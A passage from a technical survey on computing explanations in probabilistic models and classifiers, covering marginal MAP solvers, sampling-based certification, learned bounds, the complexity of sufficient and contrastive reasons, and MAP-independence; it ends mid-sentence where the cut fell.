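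Park and Darwiche use the upper bound from an unconstrained elimination order, which is 0.10 for the whole tree in the refusal example. The bounds become exact once the search fixes the cause. If the search has scored "safety rule" at 0.06, it can stop without exploring "misreading" or "none", because their bounds of 0.04 and 0 are lower.

Their solver begins with a candidate from local search, so it can discard branches from the start. It also tightens its upper bound by maximising over the explained variables as late as it can without creating a table larger than the largest one it already needs. On 100 random networks, the resulting bounds were between 93,000 and 1.5 billion times smaller than those from mini-bucket elimination, the main alternative, which splits tables that exceed a size limit into smaller ones. Some mini-bucket bounds on real networks were greater than 1, so they were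 useless as bounds on a probability.

The solver had ten minutes for each query. The medians in the table cover only the queries it solved.

| Queries | Solved | Median time to find the answer | Median time to finish the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random networks, 30 explained variables | 49 of 50 | 1.3 s | 11.9 s |
| Random networks, 40 explained variables | 43 of 50 | 3.6 s | 26.7 s |
| Pigs | 10 of 10 | 3.2 s | 4.2 s |
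| Diabetes | 6 of 10 | 4.4 s | 87.5 s |
| Barley | 3 of 10 | 33.1 s | 86.5 s |

It solved all ten queries on each of five further real networks. Some of the random networks had an estimated constrained width of 44, so elimination in a valid order would have had to store about 35 trillion numbers. On most of the networks in the table, proving that an answer was the best took several times as long as finding it. A user who stops the search early may therefore already have the best explanation, but without proof that it is the best.

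### Replacing counting with parity constraints

Branch and bound has to compute sums throughout the search, which is impractical when the treewidth is high. *Solving Marginal MAP Problems with NP Oracles and Parity Constraints* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2016) introduces XOR_MMAP, a method that replaces each sum with a series of yes-or-no questions that a solver for NP problems can answer.

When every joint value in a model has weight 0 or 1, a candidate's score is its number of solutions. A parity constraint selects a random subset of the summed-out variables and requires the number of true variables in it to be even or odd, with equal chance. Each constraint removes about half of the solutions. If a candidate has 1,024 solutions, seven constraints leave eight on average, and the probability that at least one survives is at least 7/8. Thirteen constraints leave an average of 1/8, so the probability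 that any solution survives is at most 1/8. The number of constraints needed to remove every solution therefore gives a rough estimate of the count.

Marginal MAP also requires a search for the candidate with the highest count, and Xue and colleagues combine the search and the counting in one optimisation. A single set of random constraints would not work, because the solver could choose a candidate whose solution happened to survive. If every candidate had exactly one solution, different from all the others, the highest count would be 1, but the solver could report a count close to 2ⁿ. The method therefore makes several copies of the summed-out variables, each with its own random constraints, and requires all copies to share the same values of the explained variables. It then checks whether any candidate has surviving solutions in more than half of the copies.

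With enough copies, the estimate is within a constant factor of the highest count with probability at least 1 − δ, for any chosen failure rate δ. The number of copies must grow roughly in proportion to the number of explained variables. Converting models with arbitrary weights to counts introduces a further factor of 3. Each optimisation is NP-hard, so the guarantee applies only if the solver finishes.

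Xue and colleagues tested the method on random formulas with 60 variables, 20 of them explained, and chose settings that guaranteed a result within a factor of 32 in either direction. Most optimisations took seconds, but a few ran much longer, up to a limit of 30 minutes. They compared the method with one that averages over a fixed set of samples and with a form of belief propagation. On formulas with more than 60 clauses, their method still found candidates with over a million solutions, while the other two usually returned candidates with none.

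The experiments on weighted models used only three copies, which gives a much looser guarantee. On 10 × 10 grids, which are small enough to solve exactly, the median answer was still within about a factor of 2 of the best, while the other methods' answers were around ten orders of magnitude lower. The accuracy for these models is an experimental result, and it is much better than the theorem guarantees.

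### Sampling until the answer is certified

Shorvon and colleagues certify explanations by random sampling. Their method, PAC-MAP, takes its name from "probably approximately correct". The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ. If p* is the probability of the best explanation given the evidence and p̂ is that of the explanation returned, the method guarantees that

Pr(p̂ ≥ (1 − ε) · p*) ≥ 1 − δ

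The method needs a sampler, which draws values of the explained variables at random in proportion to their probability given the evidence, and a scorer, which computes the exact probability of any values drawn. It records each distinct explanation and tracks the residual mass, which is 1 minus the total probability of all explanations seen so far. No unseen explanation can be more probable than the residual mass.

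The first stopping rule is therefore to end sampling once p̂ is at least (1 − ε) times the residual mass, which guarantees a result within the tolerance. If p̂ is at least the residual mass, the explanation is exactly optimal. In the refusal example, "safety rule" has probability 0.6 given the refusal. Once it is drawn, at most 0.4 remains for all other explanations, so the search can stop with proof that "safety rule" is optimal.

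A draw of "misreading" proves less. It has probability 0.4 and leaves 0.6, so a better explanation may exist. A second rule covers such cases by ending the search after m draws if

m ≥ (1 − ε) · ln(1/δ) / p̂

where ln is the natural logarithm. To see why this is safe, suppose the search stops with an explanation outside the tolerance, so that p̂ < (1 − ε) · p*. The rule then implies that m is greater than ln(1/δ) / p*. The best explanation must have been missing from all these draws, and the probability of that is

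(1 − p*)ᵐ ≤ e^(−m · p*) < δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the rule allows the search to return "misreading" after seven draws only if all seven produce it. The probability of this is 0.4⁷, or about 0.2 per cent.

Shorvon and colleagues prove that, apart from the small loss in replacing (1 − p*)ᵐ with an exponential, no method that relies only on random draws can stop earlier on any sequence of draws and keep the guarantee. With the exact power, which they use in another version of the method, six draws of "misreading" would be enough.

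### Min-entropy and the cost of sampling

The number of draws depends mainly on the probability of the best explanation. Shorvon and colleagues express this as the min-entropy,

h = −log₂ p*

which is 0 bits if one explanation is certain and n bits if 2ⁿ explanations are equally probable. For the cause of the refusal, it is about 0.74 bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, PAC-MAP stops after at most about 2ʰ · ln(1/δ) draws. For a fixed tolerance and failure rate, pure sampling is therefore tractable exactly when h grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of explained variables, n. If p* falls like 1/n², for example, the number of draws grows like n². If p* falls exponentially, so does the chance of ever seeing the best explanation.

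Suppose the best explanation has probability 2⁻⁴⁰. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure rate of 0.05, the second rule requires about 3 × 10¹² draws, even if the sampler finds the best explanation on the first draw. At a million draws per second, this would take 34 days.

Probabilities this small can occur even when there is little uncertainty about any single variable. If n explained variables are independent and the most likely value of each has probability 0.9, then p* is 0.9ⁿ. For a failure rate of 0.05, the bound on the number of draws is about 113,000 for 100 variables and 1.6 × 10¹⁴ for 300. But anyone who knew the variables were independent could find the best explanation immediately by choosing the most likely value of each. The theorem is about sampling without knowledge of the model's structure, so a query with high min-entropy can still be easy for a method that uses that structure.

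When explanations are nearly equally probable, sampling can be slower than checking every explanation. With 1,024 equally probable explanations and the same settings, the second rule requires 2,761 draws.

A "smooth" version of the method periodically scores all the neighbours of the best candidates, as local search does. It can also stop sooner if changing one variable of the best explanation lowers its probability only slightly. In the main experiments, which used a tolerance of 0.01, the drop had to be no more than about 1 per cent, so most of the benefit probably came from finding better candidates.

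For users with a limited budget, another version makes a fixed number of draws M and reports every guarantee they support. For each tolerance ε, the failure rate is

δ = (1 − p̂ / (1 − ε))ᴹ

For instance, a million draws with a best probability of one in a million give a failure rate of 0.33 at a tolerance of 0.1. When the search ran out of time in tests, some of these weaker guarantees were still close to the target of 0.01 for both tolerance and failure rate. The failure rate on one dataset was 0.011 at the intended tolerance, but on another it was 0.34 even at a tolerance of 0.25.

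The main experiments used probabilistic circuits learned from 20 datasets with 16 to 500 variables. On marginal MAP queries that explained 20 per cent of the variables and summed out 30 per cent, the smooth version ranked first, sometimes jointly, on 19 datasets, compared with 14 for ArgMaxProduct, a fast heuristic for circuits. When the queries explained half the variables and summed out 20 per cent, ArgMaxProduct ranked first on 14 datasets and the smooth version on 11. When PAC-MAP started from ArgMaxProduct's answer, it found a better explanation in 40 per cent of trials, and in the rest it could still supply a guarantee for the original answer.

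### What the sampler and scorer assume

The theorem bounds the number of draws and assumes that drawing and scoring a candidate are both fast. This holds in a smooth and decomposable circuit. In an arbitrary Bayesian network, however, scoring one candidate means computing Pr(q, e) / Pr(e), and each of these probabilities can be #P-hard to compute. A low min-entropy then limits the number of candidates to score but not the time needed to score each one.

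Sampling can also be slow when the evidence is rare. The simplest sampler generates complete sets of values from the network and keeps those that match the evidence. On average, one set in ten matches the refusal in the example, but only one in a billion would match an output with probability 10⁻⁹.

Kwisthout found a similar condition for inferring an agent's goals from its actions. Finding the most probable combination of goals is intractable in general, but it becomes tractable when one combination is highly probable. As with a fixed probability threshold for the MPE, few partial combinations can then remain at each stage of the search. If the best combination has probability 0.6, only one can remain. Here too, the algorithm must be able to compute the probabilities it compares.

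If the exponential time hypothesis is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an explanation close to the best one in value, structure or rank on networks of high treewidth. Kwisthout showed in his 2015 paper on treewidth that an efficient randomised algorithm may still find the best explanation with a probability clearly above 1/2 if that explanation is probable enough. He calls this fixed-parameter expectation-approximation, because the exponential part of the running time depends only on a chosen parameter, such as how improbable the best explanation is.

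Such an algorithm may not need a scorer, since it can count how often each explanation appears. In the refusal example, about 70 draws give a 95 per cent probability that "safety rule" appears most often. With a scorer, the algorithm only needs to draw "safety rule" once to identify it as the most probable cause.

### Neural solvers and learned bounds

Neural networks can do much of the work in training, before any query arrives. Several solvers from 2024 and 2025 predict an MPE directly from the evidence. Vyas, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Bound* that these predictions have no formal guarantee of quality. Shorvon and colleagues included one of these solvers, ITSELF, in their MPE tests. It ranked first on one of the 20 datasets when 20 per cent of the variables were explained, and on none when half were explained.

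A predicted explanation is safe to use as a candidate in a search. When no variables are summed out, its exact joint probability with the evidence is easy to compute and is a lower bound on the best score. A poor prediction wastes time but cannot make the search reject the best explanation. A predicted upper bound is riskier, because if it is too low, branch and bound can discard the best explanation.

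Vyas and colleagues train a separate network for each probabilistic model to predict such upper bounds. They generate 20,000 partial assignments and label each with a mini-bucket bound that is too slow to compute during a search. At 0.5 to 300 seconds per label, this would take about three hours to 69 days on a single processor, so the approach is worthwhile only if the model will be queried many times. The trained network predicts each bound in 0.001 to 0.4 seconds.

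The design addresses two kinds of error. The first is a bound that rises when the search assigns another variable. Assigning a variable cannot raise the best achievable score, so it should not raise the bound either. To ensure this, Vyas and colleagues encode an unassigned variable as zeros and any value as a pattern that includes some ones, use only positive weights in the network, and reverse the sign of the output. They found no violations in 3,000 tests, whereas an otherwise similar network without this restriction had 823 after calibration.

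The second error is predicting a bound below the true maximum. To correct for this, they measure how far the predictions fall below the labels on about 4,000 examples kept out of training, then add a margin large enough to cover a chosen share of these shortfalls, such as 99.9 per cent. They calculate a separate margin for each of six groups, based on how many variables have values. Because the labels are upper bounds on the true maximum, the margins may be larger than necessary.

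The calibrated bounds were often much tighter than classical ones. On one Bayesian network, a classical bound based on linear programming overestimated the logarithm of the best score by an average of 45 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the learned bound at the 99.9 per cent setting. In ten-minute searches on models of high treewidth, the learned bounds usually led to explanations with log scores 0.2 to 6 per cent better than those found with fast mini-bucket bounds. The unrestricted network often gave tighter bounds, but on five of these models it led to log scores 14 to 39 per cent worse.

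The 99.9 per cent guarantee applies to a single bound on a randomly chosen partial assignment like those used for calibration. It is weaker for a search, which chooses its own partial assignments and relies on many bounds in succession. If errors were independent, a path of 100 bounds would contain at least one that was too low about 10 per cent of the time.

The margins also conflict with the requirement that bounds never rise. Partial assignments with more variables fixed tend to need larger margins, so the bound could rise from one group to the next. Vyas and colleagues prevent this by capping each group's margin at that of the previous group, but some groups then fall short of the intended coverage. At the 99.9 per cent setting, the average coverage in the worst group fell to 67 per cent on the calibration data, although 22 of the 30 models had overall coverage above 99.9 per cent on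 test data.

At the 95 per cent setting, only 17 per cent of the bounds for one large grid model were valid. Vyas and colleagues describe this as consistent with the theory and mention small groups as a possible cause. With thousands of calibration examples, the cap seems a more likely cause. A user who needs a guaranteed answer can still use the learned bounds to decide which branches to explore first, and use only classical bounds to discard branches.

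## Finding the inputs that suffice for a decision

In a marginal MAP query, the questioner chooses which variables to explain, and an algorithm searches for their values. Someone who asks about a classifier's decision usually has the input and so already knows all the values. They want to know which of those values were enough to produce the decision, or which would have to change to reverse it.

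### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Suppose a spam filter looks at two features of an email. Feature x₁ is 1 if the email contains a suspicious link, and x₂ is 1 if the sender is in the user's address book. The filter marks an email as spam if it has such a link or comes from an unknown sender:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ∨ not x₂

A known contact sends an email with a suspicious link. The input is (1, 1), and the filter marks it as spam. The link alone is enough for this decision, because the filter rejects every email that contains one. The sender alone is not enough, because the filter accepts an email from a known contact if the email has no link.

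In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues define both kinds of explanation formally. Let S be a set of features and R the set of all the others, and let (x_S; z_R) be the input that takes the features in S from x and the rest from z. S is a sufficient reason for the decision on x if

f(x_S; z_R) = f(x) for every input z

and a contrastive reason if

f(z_S; x_R) ≠ f(x) for some input z

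In the example, the link is both a sufficient reason and a contrastive reason, because fixing it guarantees the decision and removing it reverses the decision. In general, every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. If a pair had none in common, one could reverse the decision by changing only features outside the sufficient reason, so that reason would not be sufficient.

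Short explanations are easier to understand, but "short" can mean two things. A smallest explanation has the fewest features of any explanation. A subset-minimal explanation has no proper subset that is also an explanation. For the function x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃) and the input (1, 1, 1), the sets {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} are both subset-minimal sufficient reasons, but only {x₁} is smallest.

### Allowing exceptions

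A sufficient reason has to hold for every possible input, however unusual, so it may need nearly all the features. A δ-sufficient set allows exceptions. If z is a random input from a distribution D, the condition is

Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ δ

Similarly, a set S of features is δ-contrastive if, with the features outside S fixed, the decision changes with probability at least δ.

The threshold δ has to be high enough for the explanation to be informative. The filter marks three of the four possible emails as spam. If all four are equally likely, the empty set is 3/4-sufficient, so an explanation that mentions no features would qualify at δ = 3/4.

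Finding the best set of at most k features means computing

max over S with |S| ≤ k of Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S)

This problem resembles marginal MAP because an algorithm has to choose something and then average over the rest, but here it chooses which features to fix rather than what values to give them. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten features out of 100.

### Hardness for Boolean circuits

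Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, prove that this change makes the problem no easier. They consider classifiers built from logical operations, with all inputs equally likely. For any δ with 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, deciding whether a δ-sufficient set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete, like marginal MAP. The result also covers neural networks, because they can compute logical operations. For example, a neuron that outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "and" when each input is 0 or 1.

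The proof is a reduction from E-MAJSAT, which asks whether some choice of y makes most values of r satisfy a formula φ(y, r). E-MAJSAT allows any values for y, but an explanation can only fix features at the values they already have, so the reduction replaces each variable yᵢ with two features, uᵢ and vᵢ. In the input to be explained, every uᵢ is 0 and every vᵢ is 1. Fixing uᵢ then represents setting yᵢ to 0, and fixing vᵢ represents setting it to 1.

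The new function equals φ(u, r) if the two features in every pair agree. If any pair disagrees, a random bit decides whether to reverse the value of φ, so the function is true with probability exactly 1/2. When a set fixes one feature from each of k pairs, all the pairs agree with probability 1/2ᵏ. If a is the fraction of values of r that satisfy φ for the chosen y, the function is true with probability

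1/2 + (a − 1/2) / 2ᵏ

This exceeds 1/2 exactly when a does. Fixing both features of a pair forces them to disagree, which gives exactly 1/2. Fixing neither feature averages over the two values of yᵢ, so one of those values would do at least as well.

Two further steps complete the reduction. The first changes the threshold from 1/2 to δ by combining the function with random events of suitable probability. The second makes it useless to fix features outside the pairs. It adds k conditions, each failing with probability 1/4 unless the set fixes one of two particular features. If a set fixed neither feature for three of these conditions, its probability would be at most (3/4)³, or about 0.42. That is too low when δ is at least 1/2, so almost all of the set's k features must be used to meet the conditions.

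### Ignoring thin margins

The yes and no cases in this reduction can differ by less than 1/2ᵏ, which is too small a difference for sampling to detect. A user who chose δ = 0.9 somewhat arbitrarily would hardly care about it. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore introduce a gap γ. An algorithm must answer yes if some set of at most k features is δ-sufficient, and no if no such set is even (δ − γ)-sufficient. In all other cases, either answer is acceptable.

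An algorithm can now check a candidate set by fixing its features, drawing the others at random 2 · ln(3) / γ² times, and counting how often the decision stays the same. The result is wrong with probability at most 1/3, and repeating the check makes errors much rarer. For a gap of γ = 0.05, 879 draws are enough, regardless of the number of features. The problem is then in NP^BPP, where BPP is the class of decision problems that efficient randomised algorithms can solve with an error probability of at most 1/3.

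Rare evidence can slow down sampling for marginal MAP, but not here, because the sampler sets the chosen features to the required values. The estimated probability also only has to be compared with a constant δ.

The gap makes it easy to check a set, but finding a small one is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number of features and α is any constant between 0 and 1. This holds with or without the gap. Returning all d features achieves a factor of d, so a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee little better than that.

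*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives a short version of the proof. For example, if a formula φ has 20 variables and δ is 0.9, the proof replaces each variable with the "and" of eight features, giving 160 features. It then adds 1,000,001 more features, and the classifier outputs yes if φ is true or if all of these extra features are 1. In the input to be explained, every feature is 1, so the classifier outputs yes.

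If φ has a solution, fixing the features of the variables that are true in it is enough. Each remaining variable is true only if its eight random features are all 1, which has probability 1/256. All the remaining variables are false with probability at least 1 − 20/256, or about 0.92, so at most 160 features suffice. If φ has no solution, only the extra features can produce a yes, and leaving even one of them free lowers the probability to 1/2, so every 0.9-sufficient set contains all 1,000,001 of them. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 6,000 of the smallest size could tell the two cases apart and so solve SAT.

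Macdonald and colleagues respond with a heuristic for neural networks. It gives each feature a relevance score between 0 and 1 and replaces the less relevant features with noise. It uses gradient descent to search for low scores that keep the network's output nearly unchanged. To avoid sampling, it passes approximate means and variances through the network layer by layer. The method outperformed established methods on two image datasets, particularly when the explanations had to be small, but it cannot rule out that a much smaller set of features would suffice.

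### When fixing more features lowers the probability

For ordinary sufficient reasons, where δ is 1, subset-minimal explanations are often easier to find than smallest ones. An algorithm starts with all the features and removes them one at a time, as long as the rest still guarantee the decision. When it can remove no more, the set is subset-minimal. This works because a set that guarantees a decision still does so when more features are added.

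Fixing more features can lower the probability of the decision. With nothing fixed, the spam filter marks an email as spam with probability 3/4. Fixing x₂ at 1 lowers this to 1/2, because a known sender counts against the decision. The probability is therefore not monotonic, so for δ below 1 a set may fail to be δ-sufficient even though one of its subsets is.

Removal still works for this filter. With δ = 3/4, it can discard the sender, which leaves the probability at 1, and then the link, which brings it down to 3/4. It fails on an example by Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*. Their classifier has three features and answers yes unless exactly two of them are 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the probabilities are:

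| Features fixed at 1 | Possible inputs | Fraction with answer yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5/8 |
| Any one | 4 | 1/2 |
| Any two | 2 | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm starts with all three features. If δ is 5/8, it stops immediately, because removing any one of them lowers the probability to 1/2. But the empty set is 5/8-sufficient, so the full set is not subset-minimal. To discover this, an algorithm has to remove several features together, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

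In the spam filter, a link always counts towards spam and a known sender always counts against it, whereas in the other classifier, whether a feature helps depends on the values of the others. Arenas and colleagues prove that removal finds a subset-minimal set for any monotone classifier, meaning one in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from yes to no. The spam filter is monotone if x₂ records an unknown sender instead of a known one. The algorithm is efficient if one can quickly count the inputs with answer yes.

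Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds subset-minimal δ-sufficient sets for decision trees in general. A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the decision. As with marginal MAP on polytrees, all the difficulty is in searching for the set, since the probability for any one set is easy to compute by adding up the probabilities of reaching each leaf.

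Their proof starts from the problem of finding a clique, a group of nodes in a graph that are all linked to one another. They reduce it to deciding whether, given a formula with two literals per clause and a partial assignment, some of the assigned variables can be released without lowering the expected number of satisfied clauses. Releasing a variable may help some clauses and harm others, and the reduction uses this trade-off to encode the search for a clique. They then build a tree in which the probability of a yes equals the expected number of satisfied clauses divided by the total number of clauses. The result for subset-minimal sets treats δ as part of the input, and Arenas and colleagues left the case of a fixed δ open. Finding a smallest set is hard for every fixed δ above 0, including δ = 1.

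The problem is easier for trees in which every subtree shares only a few features with the rest of the tree, because one can solve the problem for each subtree almost separately. Arenas and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for these trees. For other trees, they translate the problem into a SAT formula and use an existing solver.

Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider (2026), in *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models*, prove that finding smallest probabilistic explanations for decision trees is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of yes leaves or the number of no leaves, whichever is lower. For a fraud detector with thousands of leaves for legitimate payments and ten for fraud, the parameter is 10. The paper has similar results for decision lists, which apply the first matching rule in a sequence, and decision sets, whose rules have no order. For these, the parameter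 is the number of terms, which are the conditions in the rules.

### Trees, ensembles and neural networks

A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, combines the votes of many decision trees. The table compares single trees, tree ensembles and neural networks. Its results come from the works already discussed and from two others, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025). In the row for δ-sufficient sets, δ is at least 1/2 and below 1. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer can be proved by a single counterexample that is quick to check.

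| Query | Decision tree | Tree ensemble | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a given set a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there a contrastive reason with at most k features? | Polynomial time | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | NP^NP-complete | NP^NP-complete |
| How many inputs that match a given set get a yes? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |
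| Is there a δ-sufficient set with at most k features? | NP-complete | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

A contrastive reason is easy to find in a single tree. Each leaf with the opposite decision requires particular values for the features on its path, so one can count how many of these values differ from the input and choose the leaf with the lowest count. Finding a sufficient reason is a difficult covering problem because the reason must rule out all such leaves at once.

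Ensembles that decide by majority vote are hard to explain even when each tree is very small. Suppose m trees each vote yes only when three features have particular values, and another m − 1 trees always vote yes. The ensemble then answers yes exactly when at least one of the first m trees votes yes. The empty set is therefore a sufficient reason for a yes answer exactly when every possible input satisfies at least one of those m trees, and checking this is coNP-complete.

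The number of trees matters more than their size. If the number of trees is fixed, Bassan and colleagues can answer all the queries in the first, second and fourth rows in polynomial time by checking every combination of one leaf from each tree. Two trees with 1,000 leaves each have a million combinations, whereas 100 trees with four leaves each have about 10⁶⁰. The researchers therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations are important.

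Linear models add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is easier for a single linear model than for a tree, because one can rank the features by their contribution to the decision and keep as many of the top ones as necessary. But counting the matching inputs is harder than it is for trees, since it is #P-complete for linear models. With just two linear models in an ensemble, checking a sufficient reason is already coNP-complete. One model can test that a sum is not too large and the other that it is not too small, so together they can test whether some of a list of numbers add up to an exact target, which is an NP-complete problem.

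### Averaging over all inputs

The explanations so far are local, because they concern the decision on one input. A global explanation describes which features matter to the classifier's decisions in general. For δ-sufficient sets, *Unifying Formal Explanations* defines the global version by averaging the local probability over random inputs x:

E over x of Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ δ

Bassan and colleagues prove there that this average never falls when a set gains a feature. The spam filter shows how averaging removes the problem:

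| Email | Decision | Nothing fixed | Sender fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link, known sender | spam | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| No link, known sender | not spam | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Link, unknown sender | spam | 0.75 | 1 |
| No link, unknown sender | spam | 0.75 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

Fixing the sender lowers the probability for the first email but raises it for the other three. The average cannot fall when another feature is fixed. If a fraction p of the inputs with the same values on S get one decision and 1 − p get the other, two random members of this group get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another feature splits the group into smaller ones. The fractions in the smaller groups average p, so their squares average at least p², and the same holds for 1 − p.

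Removing features one at a time therefore always ends with a subset-minimal set. With 100 features, the search computes the average at most 5,050 times, and it takes polynomial time if each computation does. Each computation takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features, and for any polynomial-time classifier, including a neural network, when the distribution comes from a finite dataset. The corresponding local problem remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles even on such a dataset.

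Using the rows of a dataset as the distribution makes the computation possible but can make the result misleading. The definition then compares each row only with the rows that match it on S. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 rows and S contains 20 independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Most rows match only themselves, so the average is close to 1 even if the classifier ignores all 20 features. A small S or a large dataset avoids this problem.

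Finding a smallest global set is harder, but if the features are independent and the dataset is fixed, an algorithm that adds the most useful feature at each step is guaranteed to find a set within some factor of the smallest size. For contrastive reasons, this factor grows with the logarithm of the number of rows, because each new feature contributes less as the set grows. For sufficient reasons, each new feature contributes more (in the spam filter, the first raises the average by 0.125 and the second by 0.25), so the factor is larger and depends on how quickly the contributions grow. Both factors are constant only because the dataset is fixed, and features in real data are rarely independent. For local explanations, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a bounded factor unless P = NP, even when the dataset has only one row.

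A global explanation also may not explain an individual decision. The sender is a global 0.75-sufficient set for the spam filter, but for the email from a known contact with a suspicious link, fixing the sender preserves the decision with a probability of only 50 per cent. A developer can use the global set to learn what the filter generally relies on, but it may not help the person whose email the filter rejected. There may also be exponentially many subset-minimal global sets, so the one an algorithm returns may not be the only reasonable description of the classifier.

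### Restricting explanations to realistic inputs

All these probabilities depend on the distribution of inputs. Uniform inputs simplify proofs, but in an image they replace the free pixels with noise, and a classifier's response to noise may reveal little about how it classifies photographs. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, argue that explanations that ignore the distribution can be biased and unhelpful. They study classifiers paired with a separate detector of unrealistic inputs, and classifiers designed to account for the distribution themselves. They find that the complexity of explaining a decision can depend strongly on how complicated a distribution the system can express.

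Requiring explanations to hold only for realistic inputs can make even a very simple classifier hard to explain. Suppose a filter marks an email as spam exactly when it contains a link, and a neural network classifies emails as realistic or unrealistic. If a sufficient reason only has to hold for realistic emails, the empty set is a sufficient reason for a spam decision exactly when every email the network classifies as realistic contains a link. Checking this is coNP-complete, although the filter itself makes only one test. If the reason had to hold for all emails, the empty set would not suffice, because some emails contain no link.

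Probabilistic explanations have the same difficulty. If a Bayesian network describes the emails, finding the probability that this filter marks a random email as spam, given some of its features, is #P-hard in general because it requires computing a conditional probability. If a smooth and decomposable circuit describes them instead, a candidate set for a decision tree can be checked with one pass through the circuit per leaf and one more for the fixed features, because each leaf corresponds to particular values of a few features. Finding the smallest set remains NP-hard, because such circuits can also represent the uniform distribution, for which Arenas and colleagues proved the problem hard.

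## Measuring how much a variable mattered

A sufficient set identifies features that together are enough for a decision, but not how much each one contributed. Marginal MAP has a similar limitation, because summing out a variable hides whether its value could have changed the result. Measuring a single variable's influence requires computation beyond the original query. An algorithm may have to check every value the variable could take, weight those values by their probabilities, or average the variable's effect over everything else that might be known.

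### Could a hidden variable change the explanation?

In the refusal example, "safety rule" is the most probable cause after summing out the detail D. A user who then learned D might reach a different answer. The cause is still "safety rule" if D is a, b or c, but it is "misreading" if D is d. (The refusal rules out e.)

In *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence*, Kwisthout (2022) calls the best explanation MAP-independent of a variable if observing that variable could never change the explanation. The explanation of the refusal is therefore not MAP-independent of D. Kwisthout suggests that a decision-support system could report which unobserved variables its explanation depends on. Users would then understand the advice better and know what further evidence to collect, but he has not yet tested this in a real system.

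Under the older criterion, conditional dependence, a variable is relevant if learning its value changes the probabilities of the possible explanations. Kwisthout argues that this criterion counts too many variables as relevant. If learning a variable's value can only move the probability of the more probable of two explanations between 55 and 70 per cent, that explanation remains the more probable one whatever the value is, so the variable does little to show why it was chosen.

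He also gives an example in which learning that a hidden variable has its most likely value changes the best explanation. A component works with probability 0.6 and is faulty with probability 0.4. Given the evidence, a hypothesis has probability 0.6 if the component works and 0.3 if it is faulty. When the component's state is unknown, the hypothesis has probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48, so the best explanation is that it is false. When the component is known to work, the probability rises to 0.6, and the best explanation is that the hypothesis is true.

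Variables can also matter jointly when none matters alone. In another of Kwisthout's examples, the probability of a hypothesis depends on two hidden variables, B and E:

| | B true | B false | B unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| E true | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| E false | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| E unknown | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Learning the value of either variable alone leaves the probability below 1/2, but learning that both are true raises it to 0.60. Kwisthout calls the explanation weakly MAP-independent of the set {B, E}, because it is independent of each member. Strong MAP-independence would require the explanation to stay the same for every combination of values.

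### The cost of checking every combination

Checking 20 two-valued variables one at a time takes at most 40 marginal MAP queries, but checking them jointly can take about a million, one for each combination of values. Kwisthout proves that a threshold version of the joint check is complete for co-NP^PP, the class of problems where a PP oracle can verify a counterexample showing that the answer is "no". Here, a counterexample is a combination of values that changes the explanation. Deciding whether such a combination exists is NP^PP-complete, like marginal MAP.

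The proof uses the network built from a formula φ, with "V is true" as the explanation. For φ = x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃), this explanation is the most probable when x₁ is true, but not when x₁ is false. MAP-independence requires a majority for every value of x₁, whereas Marginal MAP searches for one value that gives a majority.

In Kwisthout's threshold version, the problem is to decide whether Pr(h, r, e) exceeds a number s for every combination r of values of the variables under test, where h is the explanation and e the evidence. He notes that a single threshold can be too strict for some combinations and too loose for others, and that some networks have no suitable threshold. However, the hardness does not depend on using a threshold. In the network used for the proof, V has only two values and every r is equally probable, so "V is true" is more probable than "V is false" exactly when it passes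 the threshold.

The joint check is fixed-parameter tractable if four quantities are small: the number of explained variables, the number of variables under test, the number of values per variable, and the treewidth. Low treewidth is unnecessary if only a few other variables are summed out. Checking a single hidden variable is tractable whenever marginal MAP is, and Kwisthout expects this to be enough for typical decision-support systems. Finding the largest set of variables that the explanation does not depend on may be harder. He places this problem in NP with an oracle for NP^PP, but could not prove it complete for that class.

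### How likely is a decision to survive?

MAP-independence gives a one-in-a-million value of a hidden variable the same importance as a likely one. The same-decision probability, or SDP, takes these probabilities into account. Suppose a system makes a decision because the probability of a hypothesis d, given evidence e, is at least a threshold T. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, define the SDP as the probability that the decision would stay the same after learning the hidden variables H:

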